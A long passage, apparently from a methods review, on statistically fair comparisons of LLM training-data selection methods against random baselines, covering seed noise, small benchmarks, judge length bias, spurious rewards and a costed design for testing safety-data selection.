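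Comparing scores within each benchmark would avoid this problem. A sign test, which counts only wins and losses, would give the hypothetical method a p-value of 1/64, or about 0.016, for winning six out of six. That p-value is still too low, because the study counts IFEval twice and all six scores come from one trained model.

The random draws allow a better test of the averages. Xia and colleagues ran each method once, so each comparison is between one run and the mean of five random runs. If the methods vary as much as random selection does, this difference has a standard error of 0.73 × √(1 + 1/5), or 0.80 points, and must exceed about 1.7 points to be significant. None of the 24 results is significantly better than random selection and nine are significantly worse, whereas chance alone would produce about one significant result in one direction or the other. The data are therefore stronger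 evidence against some of the methods than the published tests suggest, because those tests could detect only improvements and gave a high p-value to any method that did much worse than random.

### What it takes to show equality

A p-value above 0.05 may only mean that the study had too few runs to detect a difference, so it does not show that two methods are equal. To show that they are equivalent, researchers must first choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests to rule out that the first method is better or worse than the second by more than the margin. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

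*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) applies this procedure to two variants of a language model. With a margin of 0.01 in loss and three seeds each, it finds them equivalent (p = 0.0034). Three seeds were enough because the loss varied very little between runs. The margin was also smaller than the gaps of 0.015 and 0.034 between these variants and the other two designs in the experiment, so it wasn't wide enough for every design to pass as equivalent.

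Benchmark averages would need more runs. With a standard deviation of 0.80 and an equivalence margin of one point, each method would need about 11 runs for an 80% chance of showing equivalence, even if the two methods were truly equal, and about 44 runs with a half-point margin. Two of the eight selection and reweighting methods in the DataFlex-RL experiments have 95% intervals entirely within one point of zero, but Liang and colleagues report no equivalence margin and state that their results do not establish equivalence.

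### The best of several methods

A paper that tests several methods usually draws attention to the best one. Its score is biased upward, because the method that comes out on top has often had a lucky run. If every method is exactly as good as random selection and runs once, with independent normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 0.80, the best is expected to beat the true random average by:

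| Number of methods | Expected lead of the best |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 points |
| 4 | 0.8 points |
| 8 | 1.1 points |
| 16 | 1.4 points |

The expected lead is smaller if the methods' scores are correlated, for example because they choose many of the same examples. It also shrinks when each method is run more than once, falling from 1.1 points to about 0.7 with three runs of each of eight methods. A researcher can avoid the bias by choosing the winner on one set of seeds and measuring its lead on new ones.

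Many studies make the bias worse by repeating their runs unevenly. Xia and colleagues, like Diddee and Ippolito, describe repeating the random baseline but not the methods. Averaging makes the baseline more accurate, but each method's score keeps the full noise of a single run. In the OpenHermes example, the difference between a method and the baseline would have a standard deviation of 0.80 points even with unlimited random runs, compared with 0.66 with three runs each of the method and the baseline.

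Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose a remedy for a related problem. They study prompts that contain a few worked examples. Researchers often try many such prompts on a small test and report the best accuracy. In this setting, a random baseline guesses the answers at random and has nothing to do with random training data. Yauney and Mimno argue that the best of t prompts should have to beat the best of t random guessers, not the average one. The expected accuracy of the best guesser on n questions is

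(1/n) × Σ k × [F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t]

where the sum runs over k from 0 to n, and F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k questions right. On a test with 100 two-choice questions, the average guesser scores 50%, but the best of ten is expected to score 57.5%.

"Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning" tested 200 choices of prompt examples for each of 288 combinations of model, task and number of examples. The best choice beat the ordinary baseline, the expected accuracy of random guessing, in 255 combinations. It beat the maximum baseline, the expected best accuracy from 200 sets of random guesses, in only 199, so 22% of the apparent successes failed the stricter test. The ordinary baseline was slightly better at predicting whether the winning prompt would beat guessing on held-out questions (82% correct against 79%), but it wrongly predicted success more often.

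The same idea works for data selection, with random subsets in place of random guessers. On OpenHermes with Qwen2-7B, DiverseEvol was the best of six methods and led the random mean by 1.5 points, but it led the best of the five random draws by only 0.3. If all six methods were no better than random, the chance that at least one would lead the mean by 1.5 points is about 19%, even if the random mean and standard deviation are treated as exact. The maximum baseline applies only to the runs that researchers used to pick the winner. If they retrain the winner with new seeds, the ordinary random average is the right comparison.

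Methods that search for a good subset need a similar control. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* repeats its search three times with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, scoring 42.28, 42.23 and 41.69, and reports the median run instead of the best. Even the lowest run beat the strongest competing method by 1.15 points. But each search could test up to 15 candidates in full, so a matching random baseline would test 15 random subsets and keep the best. Keeping the best would add about 1.4 points to the random average if the spread were the same as in the OpenHermes example. The spread may be smaller in this experiment, which used another model and other tests.

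### Noise on small reasoning benchmarks

Research on reinforcement learning often relies on very small tests. AIME 2024 has 30 questions and AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, has 40, so each question is worth 3.3 points on AIME and 2.5 on AMC. In the CircuitLens experiments, selecting low-scoring problems led to a result 1.6 points below random selection on AIME 2024, an average difference of about half a question.

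Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured the evaluation noise by testing the same trained models repeatedly with different sampling seeds. These are the mean scores and standard deviations for two models from DeepSeek, with ten seeds for each competition and three for MATH-500:

| Benchmark | Questions | 1.5B model | 7B model |
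|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 52.3 ± 6.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 71.5 ± 3.9 | 91.5 ± 2.7 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 84.9 ± 0.3 | 94.1 ± 0.3 |

They recommend at least ten evaluation seeds for small benchmarks. Averaging ten would reduce the smaller model's sampling noise on AIME 2024 from 4.8 points to about 1.5, but it would not reduce the noise from the choice of questions. For a model that gets 28.7% of 30 questions right, the total standard error of a single run is √(0.287 × 0.713 / 30), or 8.3 points. Subtracting the measured sampling variance from the total variance leaves a standard error of about 6.7 points from the choice of questions. Comparing two models question by question cancels part of this noise, but a small lead on 30 questions is still weak evidence about general mathematical ability.

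These repeated tests did not confirm some published gains. Open-RS, a family of models trained further from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, was reported to gain 10 to 15 points on AIME, AMC and OlympiadBench, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement. Hardware and evaluation software can also change a method's score. Running the same evaluation on five computing clusters changed one Open-RS model's AIME 2024 score by up to eight points, and switching evaluation software lowered another model's score from 22.2 to 17.7. If researchers copy the random baseline's score from an earlier paper instead of running the baseline on their own system, they can mistake such differences for an effect of selection.

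Rankings from small test sets can be unreliable outside mathematics too. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about reinforcement learning on one or a few GPUs, describes a ranking that changed when the test set grew from 36 samples to 500.

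## Gains that hold on one benchmark and not on others

Running more seeds and more test questions can show that a method's gain on one benchmark is real, but not that it would appear on a different benchmark. The same trained model can beat the random baseline on one test and lose to it on another, so which method looks better depends on which tests the researchers chose.

In Diddee and Ippolito's tests of selection methods, random selection did worse than every other method on MMLU for all four datasets, but it was competitive on an average of seven tasks, especially at larger budgets. MMLU was a poor basis for ranking methods in this study because their scores barely differed. With 1,000 examples, AlpaGasus, IFD and longest-response selection all scored between 34.3% and 35.4%, compared with 25% for guessing, whichever dataset and training settings the researchers used.

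Researchers use both AlpacaEval and IFEval to measure how well a model follows instructions, but methods' scores on the two were only weakly correlated at the smallest budget. At the larger budget, methods that did well on one tended, if anything, to do worse on the other. IFEval checks whether a response meets explicit requirements, while AlpacaEval records which response a judge prefers. Diddee and Ippolito used length-adjusted win rates, so a judge's preference for long answers is unlikely to fully explain the difference.

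On a fourth benchmark, LLMBar, every subset, random or selected, did worse than the full data, which had no such advantage on the other benchmarks. LLMBar shows a model two responses to an instruction and tests whether it can identify the one that follows the instruction. Judging responses may need more training examples than writing them. The test used only 100 pairs, so a score near 50% has a standard error of five points, but the full data's lead was consistent.

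### IFD's best and worst scores

The results for IFD on the 5.8-million-example pool show how far apart two benchmarks can be. Ivison and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 326,000 examples chosen by each method:

| Benchmark | IFD | Highest perplexity | Source-balanced random |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.7 | 49.1 | 51.5 |
| GSM8K | 21.8 | 10.5 | 21.8 |
| BBH | 41.2 | 39.4 | 45.1 |
| TyDiQA | 39.5 | 49.4 | 50.7 |
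| HumanEval | 27.7 | 21.6 | 32.2 |
| SQuAD | 17.0 | 80.3 | 87.9 |
| AlpacaEval | 57.4 | 5.6 | 43.2 |

IFD beat source-balanced random selection by 14 points on AlpacaEval and lost by 71 on SQuAD. Its average over all seven benchmarks was 11.8 points lower, but two reading tests, SQuAD and TyDiQA, accounted for the entire gap, and both methods averaged 38.8 on the other five. Compared with uniform random selection, IFD's average was 8.8 points lower over all seven benchmarks but 3.9 points higher over those five. A researcher who happened to leave out the reading tests could have reported IFD as an improvement over uniform random selection.

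IFD has this profile partly because it strongly favours ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT that makes up only 1.7% of the pool. IFD keeps examples with high scores, which are those in which the instruction barely lowers the loss on the answer. Suppose the answer to a reading question is a person's name. The model can't guess the name without the passage, so reading it might lower the loss from 6.0 to 0.6, for a score of 0.1. In a long chat response, most words can be predicted from the words before them, so reading the question might lower the loss only from 1.2 to 1.1, for a score of 0.92.

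A model trained mostly on chat responses is likely to write long answers, which SQuAD's scoring penalizes. The score for each question combines precision P, the share of the response's words that appear in the reference answer, with recall R, the share of the reference's words that appear in the response:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the reference is two words long and the model gives it correctly in a 20-word sentence, precision is 0.1, recall is 1 and the F1 score is 18%. IFD's 17.0 could therefore come from a model that usually finds the right answer. Ivison and colleagues noticed in pilot experiments that correct but wordy answers scored lower, so they put three worked examples in each prompt to show the expected format. On GSM8K, where the scoring program takes the last number in a response of any length, IFD tied with source-balanced random selection.

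IFD probably failed on SQuAD because it left out too many examples with short answers, not because of the chat data it included. The hand-assembled Tülu 2 mixture contains about 112,000 ShareGPT examples, a third of the total, but also about 99,000 FLAN examples, many with short answers. It scored 86.9 on SQuAD and 54.4 on AlpacaEval. Selecting for high perplexity favored FLAN instead, and scored 80.3 on SQuAD but only 5.6 on AlpacaEval.

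### Ranking the same models twice

Liang and colleagues measured how much the choice of benchmarks changes a ranking in reinforcement learning. For nine training configurations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with three seeds each, they computed two summary scores from the same trained models. One was the average of five mathematics benchmarks and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The other was the 12-benchmark score from their main experiment, a third of which comes from logic.

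The winners changed completely. On the first score, the two best methods were keeping the largest advantages and doubling the weight of middling rewards. On the second, they were selecting by reward per token and filtering by solve rate. The rank correlation between the two orderings was −0.33. For n items, where d is the difference between an item's two ranks, this correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

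It equals 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other.

Nine configurations are too few to show that the two scores favour opposite methods. Two unrelated rankings of nine items have a correlation at least this far from zero nearly 40% of the time, and an approximate 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.8 to 0.4. The result does make strong agreement unlikely. It's also somewhat surprising, because the six benchmarks in the first score carry four ninths of the weight in the second, which should push the correlation up. But the nine configurations differed by only 0.90 points on the first score, compared with 3.31 on the second, so much of the first ranking may be seed noise.

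Leaving out logic changed the ranking more than adjusting the weights did. Two other ways of averaging all 12 benchmarks gave rankings that correlated at 0.88 with the balanced one, and dropping any single benchmark gave correlations between 0.78 and 0.98. Some of this agreement is automatic, since the scores share most or all of their data. But the methods had different strengths. Doubling the weight of middling rewards gave the highest logic score, 59.0, and the lowest science score, 44.2.

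### Putting the answer where the program looks

Format can also raise scores on tests other than SQuAD. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much of the improvement after RLVR comes from format alone. Training on mathematics often teaches a model to put its final answer in a marked box. Many scoring programs read only the box, or read it first, so a model can gain points on a multiple-choice test by putting the same answers in the box.

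Lyu scored the outputs of four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning, on MMLU, a harder version of MMLU and a school science test. With scoring programs from public code, training appeared to raise accuracy by an average of 22.5 points. With a program that also accepts answers stated in the text, the gain was 4.0 points. Format therefore accounted for 82% of the apparent gain, or 77% when language models read the responses in place of the program. Among outputs with a readable answer, 27% contained a boxed answer before training and 58% did after.

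The effect almost disappeared for a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe. Lyu also applied some of the programs to benchmarks that their developers had not used them for, so the 82% does not apply directly to published results. Still, for the same pair, benchmark and prompt, the largest and smallest gains from the public programs differed by a median of 15 points, far more than most selection methods gain over random selection.

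A random baseline gives some protection, because a model trained on random prompts with the same reward also learns to use the box. The protection is weaker in instruction tuning, where the model copies the format of its training responses. A selection criterion that favours one format can then raise or lower the score for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the examples.

### Judges that prefer long answers

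On open-ended tests, the judge can introduce a similar bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier findings that model judges prefer longer answers more strongly than people do, and that reward models also favour length.

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) changed only the prompt given to a version of GPT-4. The model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when asked to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

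Their correction fits a regression to the judge's decisions. It models the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer as

σ(model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term)

The model term represents the general difference between the two models, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the judge. Setting the length term to zero estimates the win rate if both models had written equally long answers. For example, if two models are equally good, φ is 1, and one model's answers are longer by one standard deviation, the model with longer answers has a win rate of 68% before correction and 50% after.

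The correction narrowed GPT-4's range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. But much of the effect remained for some models. Switching from the concise to the detailed prompt raised Claude 2.1's win rate by 15 points before the correction and by 12 after it. Part of that rise may be legitimate, since a very concise answer can leave out something useful.

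The regression also needs both short and long answers from each model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the estimate can be wrong without them, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. A model trained on only the longest responses may not write enough short ones. Someone could also exploit the correction by cutting off answers to questions that the model handles badly, so that the regression attributes their poor quality to their length. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty on the length coefficient to prevent this.

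Judges differ in their bias about answer length. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), all the judges preferred a complete answer to a truncated one, but three, including a Llama model, also preferred expanded versions of answers, while Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones and GPT-4o was almost neutral. Two selection studies that used different judges could therefore reach different conclusions from the same responses. In preference tuning, one judge's scores rose as the model's responses shrank to nothing.

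### Sample questions from the benchmark itself

Targeted methods can fit a benchmark more directly, because their query sets usually come from it. Ivison and colleagues selected data using 50 of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions and tested on the other 755. For GSM8K and BBH, their queries were the worked examples that appear in the test prompts. The query questions shared the tests' style, subjects and answer format, though none were in the test sets.

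The experiments with Arena Hard questions check whether the method still works without this help. RDS+ lost little on the Tülu 2 pool and a lot on the Tülu 3 pool, which looks like success on one and failure on the other. But most of the separate benchmarks moved in the same direction on both:

| Benchmark | Change on Tülu 2 pool | Change on Tülu 3 pool |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −2.1 | −5.5 |
| GSM8K | +1.0 | +1.1 |
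| BBH | −0.8 | −6.9 |
| TyDiQA | −4.5 | −22.7 |
| HumanEval | −3.3 | −8.1 |
| SQuAD | −7.7 | −23.9 |
| AlpacaEval | +13.8 | +4.3 |
| Average | −0.5 | −8.8 |

The method seemed to transfer well on the first pool mainly because a large gain on AlpacaEval offset losses on five other benchmarks. Without AlpacaEval, the average loss on that pool grows from 0.5 to 2.9 points. AlpacaEval was hardly an independent test of transfer, because both it and Arena Hard consist of open-ended requests scored by a judge model. On the second pool, the model already scored 80.2 on AlpacaEval with the original query set, which left less room for a gain to offset the losses.

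The losses may have been larger on the Tülu 3 pool because of what the two pools contain. The Tülu 2 pool is dominated by FLAN and Open Orca, which adds model-written explanations to FLAN questions, so only an extreme selection, such as IFD's, avoids ordinary reading and reasoning tasks. FLAN makes up only 20% of the Tülu 3 pool, which also contains 235,000 WildChat conversations, so selecting with a query set of chat requests can more easily leave out short-answer tasks. Ivison and colleagues also used different base models and budgets for the two pools, which may have contributed to the difference.

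### Gains that depend on the model

A gain can also depend on the combination of model and test. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and randomly assigned rewards. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. The same training with random rewards often failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

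Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 reaches the upper limit at 0.6. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so clipping never stops it from rising. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, reasoned in computer code in 65% of its responses before training with random rewards and in more than 90% afterward.

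Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute these uneven gains to contamination, meaning that the test questions were in the model's pretraining data. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether they could reproduce the rest exactly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems and 20% of AIME 2024 problems, but for none from AIME 2025 or another recent test. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8% of MATH-500 problems. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems, it improved steadily with correct rewards but not with random rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise suggests that such rewards make the model retrieve stored answers.

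Contamination can't explain every case, however. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, included a set of puzzles called Operation, for which neither model they tested could reproduce any of the missing text:

| Model and test | Before training | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 53.6 | 82.4 |
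| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH | 45.2 | 32.7 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |

Random rewards helped both models on Operation. Wu, Wang and colleagues argue that training with random rewards works when a model can already solve a task in at least some attempts. Chen et al. (2026) also argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that random rewards can help without contamination.

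Even two checkpoints of one model can gain different amounts from the same training. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained two OLMo 2 checkpoints on identical responses with identical random rewards, then tested them on synthetic arithmetic problems. One checkpoint came from the end of general pretraining, and the other from shortly after the developers switched to a more carefully chosen data mixture. With one set of responses, the earlier checkpoint gained 2.9 points on average over 16 runs and the later one gained 13.7. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the competing explanations and describes the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

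This debate affects data selection because many RLVR selection studies train Qwen models and test them on MATH-500 or AIME 2024. If random rewards can raise a score by 21 points, a similar gain over the untrained model is no evidence that the chosen prompts were good. Comparing against a model trained on randomly chosen prompts removes much of this problem, since both models benefit from training. But if almost any training improves the score, the test may not distinguish good prompts from poor ones.

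The choice of benchmark may affect the CircuitLens results. The low-scoring subset did worse than random selection on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B can partly reproduce, but better on Minerva, where the model could reproduce only 0.4% of the problems. These differences are too small to show that contamination hid an advantage, but the results on Minerva and on the other two benchmarks would lead to different conclusions about the method.

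Liang and colleagues compared all 15,000 of their training prompts with their test items and found no matches. This rules out leakage from their own training data, but Qwen may still have seen the test questions during pretraining.

### When a specialised gain is enough

A gain on one benchmark is useful to someone who needs what that benchmark measures. Diddee and Ippolito expect selection to be more reliable when the target is known in advance. A developer who wants a small model for arithmetic word problems has good reason to use RDS+, which scored 35.2 on GSM8K with 326,000 examples, compared with 21.8 for source-balanced random selection. Poor SQuAD scores may not matter for a chat assistant whose users never want two-word answers. Even a gain that comes only from answer format is useful if another program will read the model's answers from a box.

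This defence works only if the benchmark represents the intended use. IFD's 14-point lead on AlpacaEval came from a version of the test without length correction, so it may overstate how much users would prefer the model. An improvement that depends on memorized test questions is even less useful, because it will not carry over to new ones. The defence does not apply to a method presented as target-free, since the purpose of such a method is to improve the model in general.

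Researchers also have to name the target benchmark before they see the results. A method that is only as good as random selection has a 99% chance of beating it on at least one of seven benchmarks if the results are independent.

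## Designing a fair comparison for alignment training

Suppose a team has a million user queries and a score that predicts how useful each one would be for alignment training. The team plans to choose some queries, pay for good responses to them, and add the resulting pairs to 20,000 ordinary instruction examples before fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model. It wants to know whether choosing queries by score works better than choosing them at random. The prices in this example are invented.

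### The claim and the scarce resource

Training on the whole pool would require a million responses, so the team can't compare selection by score with training on the full data. It can test whether selection by score beats random selection with the same number of responses, or at the same total cost. The equal-cost comparison is the main test because the team is deciding whether to pay for scoring.

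Human review is the scarce resource. A strong model drafts each response and a person checks it, which costs $2 per response. Scoring takes one call to a judge model per query, at a tenth of a cent each, or $1,000 for the whole pool. Selecting 500 queries by score and getting responses to them therefore costs $2,000, the same as getting responses to 1,000 random queries.

A different score would change this calculation. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scored safety prompts from a language model's internal features in 10.7 milliseconds each. At that rate, scoring a million queries would take about three GPU-hours and cost about $12 at $4 an hour, as much as six responses. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) generated 64 responses per prompt to measure how often a model gave harmful answers,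 which would require 64 million responses for the same million queries.

### The control arms

Each arm of the experiment adds a different set of responses to the same 20,000 ordinary examples:

| Arm | Responses added | Cost of one subset | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples only | 0 | $0 | Fine-tuning itself |
| Uniform random | 500 | $1,000 | Number of responses |
| Larger uniform random | 1,000 | $2,000 | Total cost |
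| Stratified random | 500 | $1,500 | Coverage of rare categories |
| Highest scores | 500 | $2,000 | – |
| Highest scores within categories | 500 | $2,500 | – |

The team also tests the model before any fine-tuning. The two stratified arms take 50 queries from each of ten categories: seven kinds of harmful request, two kinds of harmless request that look harmful, and ordinary requests. Because both arms cover the same categories, comparing them shows what the score adds. Every arm must use the same filters and the same procedure for writing responses.

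### Rare prompts

Random sampling is weakest at finding rare prompts. If one query in 1,000 concerns a particular danger, a random draw of 500 misses that danger with probability 0.999^500, or about 61%. If there are four such dangers, each equally rare, the draw has about a 2% chance of including at least one query about each.

A stratified draw solves this only if the team can find the rare queries. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It would flag 900 real cases and 9,990 false ones, so a quota of 50 flagged queries would contain only about four real cases. A strong model could check all 10,890 flagged queries at a cent each, or about $109 in total. Doing this for four rare categories accounts for most of the extra $500 in the table.

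In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) measured how much category coverage helps. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 20,000 ordinary examples and up to 1,000 examples from a pool of 2,483 safety examples. They repeated the random draw ten times. The table gives the percentage of adversarial prompts that produced an unsafe response.

| Safety examples | Uniform random | Balanced across harm categories | Balanced, refusals of harmful requests only |
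|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7 | 49.5 | 46.9 |
| 150 | 27.4 | 23.4 | 20.4 |
| 250 | 14.4 | 13.3 | 11.9 |
| 500 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 6.3 |

With 150 examples, balancing the categories lowered the rate by four points, and using only refusals lowered it by another three. By linear interpolation, about 50 more random examples would have lowered it by the same amount. At 500 examples, doubling the number of random examples helped more than either kind of selection. The team therefore needs the larger random arm.

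The stratified arm matters most when a method's reported lead is very large. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on seven ordinary tasks and added 1% safety data. Their score favours examples whose reference answer is a much clearer refusal than the model's own answer. The table gives the average attack success rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the percentage of harmful prompts it answered unsafely, with safety examples from two public datasets.

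| Safety data added | BeaverTails | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Uniform random | 59.2 | 7.5 |
| Longest responses | 50.2 | 53.7 |
| Refusals, balanced across categories | 27.9 | 6.0 |
| Highest scores, refusals only | 13.7 | 4.3 |

On BeaverTails, selecting data by the score beat uniform random selection by 45 points, but balanced refusals gained 31 of those points without the score. BeaverTails contains both harmful and safe answers, and the uniform sample probably included some harmful ones, since training on it left the model less safe than using no safety data. A random sample of refusals would have shown how much of those 31 points came from filtering and how much from balancing. Selecting the longest responses is often a strong control in general instruction tuning, but it was a poor one here.

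### Tuning and number of runs

The team tries three learning rates for each arm, with two short pilot runs at each rate. It should choose the rate using the same safety and helpfulness measures as in the final comparison, on separate development prompts. It must not rely on task accuracy alone. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold, accuracy improved on most tasks, but the models became much more likely to answer harmful requests.

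A safety team should also check its scoring programs before training. Liang and colleagues ran a known model through their evaluation before each set of experiments to confirm that the programs could read the model's answers. A safety team can do the same with responses that people have already labelled as refusals, helpful answers or harmful answers.

Pham and colleagues report an attack success rate of 8.7% plus or minus 0.9 points for 500 random examples, which gives a first estimate of the noise. If that is a 95% interval over ten runs, the standard deviation between runs is about 1.3 points, and detecting a two-point difference with 80% power takes about eight runs per arm. At 150 examples, the standard deviation is about five points, and the same test would take roughly 100 runs per arm. Each run of a random arm uses a new draw of examples.

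### Four outcomes instead of one average

Average accuracy can't show whether a model became safer. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K with safety data from BeaverTails, the random and scored versions had similar accuracy, at 65.8% and 66.5%, but their attack success rates were 67.7% and 18.7%.

The team measures four things separately:

- **Harmful compliance:** the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its refusals.
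- **Over-refusal:** the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, including some that look harmful.
- **Helpfulness:** the length-adjusted win rate on ordinary requests.
- **General ability:** the average score on benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K.

The harmful test prompts also need to be balanced across categories. A sample of 2,000 ordinary user queries would contain only about two from a category that makes up 1 in 1,000 queries. With 300 prompts in each harmful category and a compliance rate of 10%, the standard error of each category's rate is about 1.7 percentage points.

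Low harmful compliance proves little by itself, because a model that refuses every request has a harmful compliance rate of zero. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports significant over-refusal after training on just ten examples, all harmful requests.

Gupta and colleagues show how selecting prompts by a score can improve one outcome and harm another. They kept prompts that a model answered harmfully in some, but not all, of 64 attempts. They then trained on either the hardest half of these prompts or a random half, paired with the model's own safe responses. In a second version, they mixed in an equal number of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. Both columns below show results on test prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks and harmless look-alikes.

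| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Harmful compliance | Refusal of harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.5 | 22.4 |
| Random half | 3.1 | 78.6 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 |
| Random half, mixed | 7.9 | 30.0 |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1 | 49.0 |

In the mixed version, choosing the hardest prompts lowered harmful compliance by 2.8 points but raised refusal of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones by 19 points. Measuring only harmful compliance would have made this look like a clear success. Each arm had a single training run, so the exact differences are uncertain, but a 3-billion-parameter model showed the same trade-off.

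The same three safety classifiers measured prompt difficulty and judged the final models. If the classifiers wrongly flag a certain style of response, the score will favour prompts that produce it, and training may then remove the style without making the model safer. The team should evaluate with a judge that was not used for scoring, labelling or training, and have people check a sample of responses without knowing which arm they came from. When Oh and colleagues used the same weak judge for labelling and evaluation, win rates could rise even as general ability fell.

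Two other studies report clear safety gains over random selection but leave part of this trade-off unmeasured. Li, Yu and colleagues chose 1,200 prompts from a safety dataset of 26,000. The average unsafe rate across six sets of harmful prompts was 13.1% with random selection and 8.9% when they maximized the number of safety-related features covered per word. Choosing prompts to cover the fewest features gave 13.2%, about the same as random, which casts some doubt on whether coverage explains the gain. This experiment did not measure over-refusal, but in a separate experiment, a model trained only on the paper's selected safety data refused 56% of harmless test prompts.

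*DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) selected 30,000 of 259,000 safety preference pairs, favouring pairs that would push the model in different directions. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the average attack success rate was 18.9% with random pairs, 3.4% with this method, and 17.1% with DEITA, whose scores were not designed for safety. With an 8-billion-parameter model, DEITA did much worse than random selection. Another method reduced attack success to zero on three tests but made the model refuse 39% of harmless prompts. The study's utility score would not reliably detect such refusals, because it averages a test of truthfulness and a test involving toxic language. The study does not report how much results varied between random draws.

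### The decision rule

Before the main runs, the team writes down its rule for adopting the score. The 95% interval for the change in harmful compliance relative to the larger random arm must lie entirely below zero. The intervals for over-refusal, helpfulness and general ability must also rule out a worsening of more than two points. The hardest-half method would fail this rule if its 19-point increase in refusals persisted over repeated runs.

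The score must then pass the same rule when the two stratified arms are compared. If it beats the larger random arm but not stratified random selection, the team should balance its categories and skip the score.

Requiring success on all four outcomes reduces the risk of adopting a bad score by chance but increases the risk of missing a good one. If a good score has an 80% chance of succeeding on each outcome and the outcomes are independent, it passes all four only 41% of the time. With twelve matched seeds per arm, the chance for each outcome rises to about 96% and the combined chance to about 85%, assuming that every outcome has a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The team therefore plans twelve runs per arm instead of eight, and adds more if the pilot runs show more noise than assumed.

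### A second pool and a second model

The *DataRx* results show why one pool isn't enough. For Llama-3, the score beat balanced refusals by 14.2 points on BeaverTails but only 1.7 on Aegis. The leads were 10.4 and 1.0 points for Qwen2.5, and 9.3 and 2.9 for Mistral. The score helped in all six cases, but a team with a pool like Aegis might reasonably decide the gain didn't justify computing the score. In targeted selection, Nayak and colleagues found that changing the pool could even change which method was best.

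The team repeats the larger random arm, the stratified random arm, and both scored arms in two new settings: a second pool with the original model, and the original pool with a model from another family. If the score depends on the model being trained, the team must recompute it for the new model. If the score passes only in the original setting, the team can still use it there but has no basis for recommending it more widely.

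### The bill and cheaper tests

The full plan needs 72 main runs, 96 repeat runs and 84 pilot runs for tuning. Based on the training speed that Li, Yu and colleagues report, each full run would take about four GPU-hours. Even if the pilot runs are full length, training costs about $4,200. Responses cost far more because every new random draw needs its own. Each pool requires about 19,000 responses, and two pools cost $76,000. Scoring, category labels and evaluation bring the total to about $85,000.

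That is a lot to spend on deciding how to choose 500 queries once. The expense makes sense if the team will use the score for many rounds of data collection, or if a mistake could cause serious harm. Otherwise, the simplest way to save money is to have a strong model write the responses for every arm without human review. At two cents per response, the whole test would cost less than $10,000. A smaller check with reviewed responses would still be useful.

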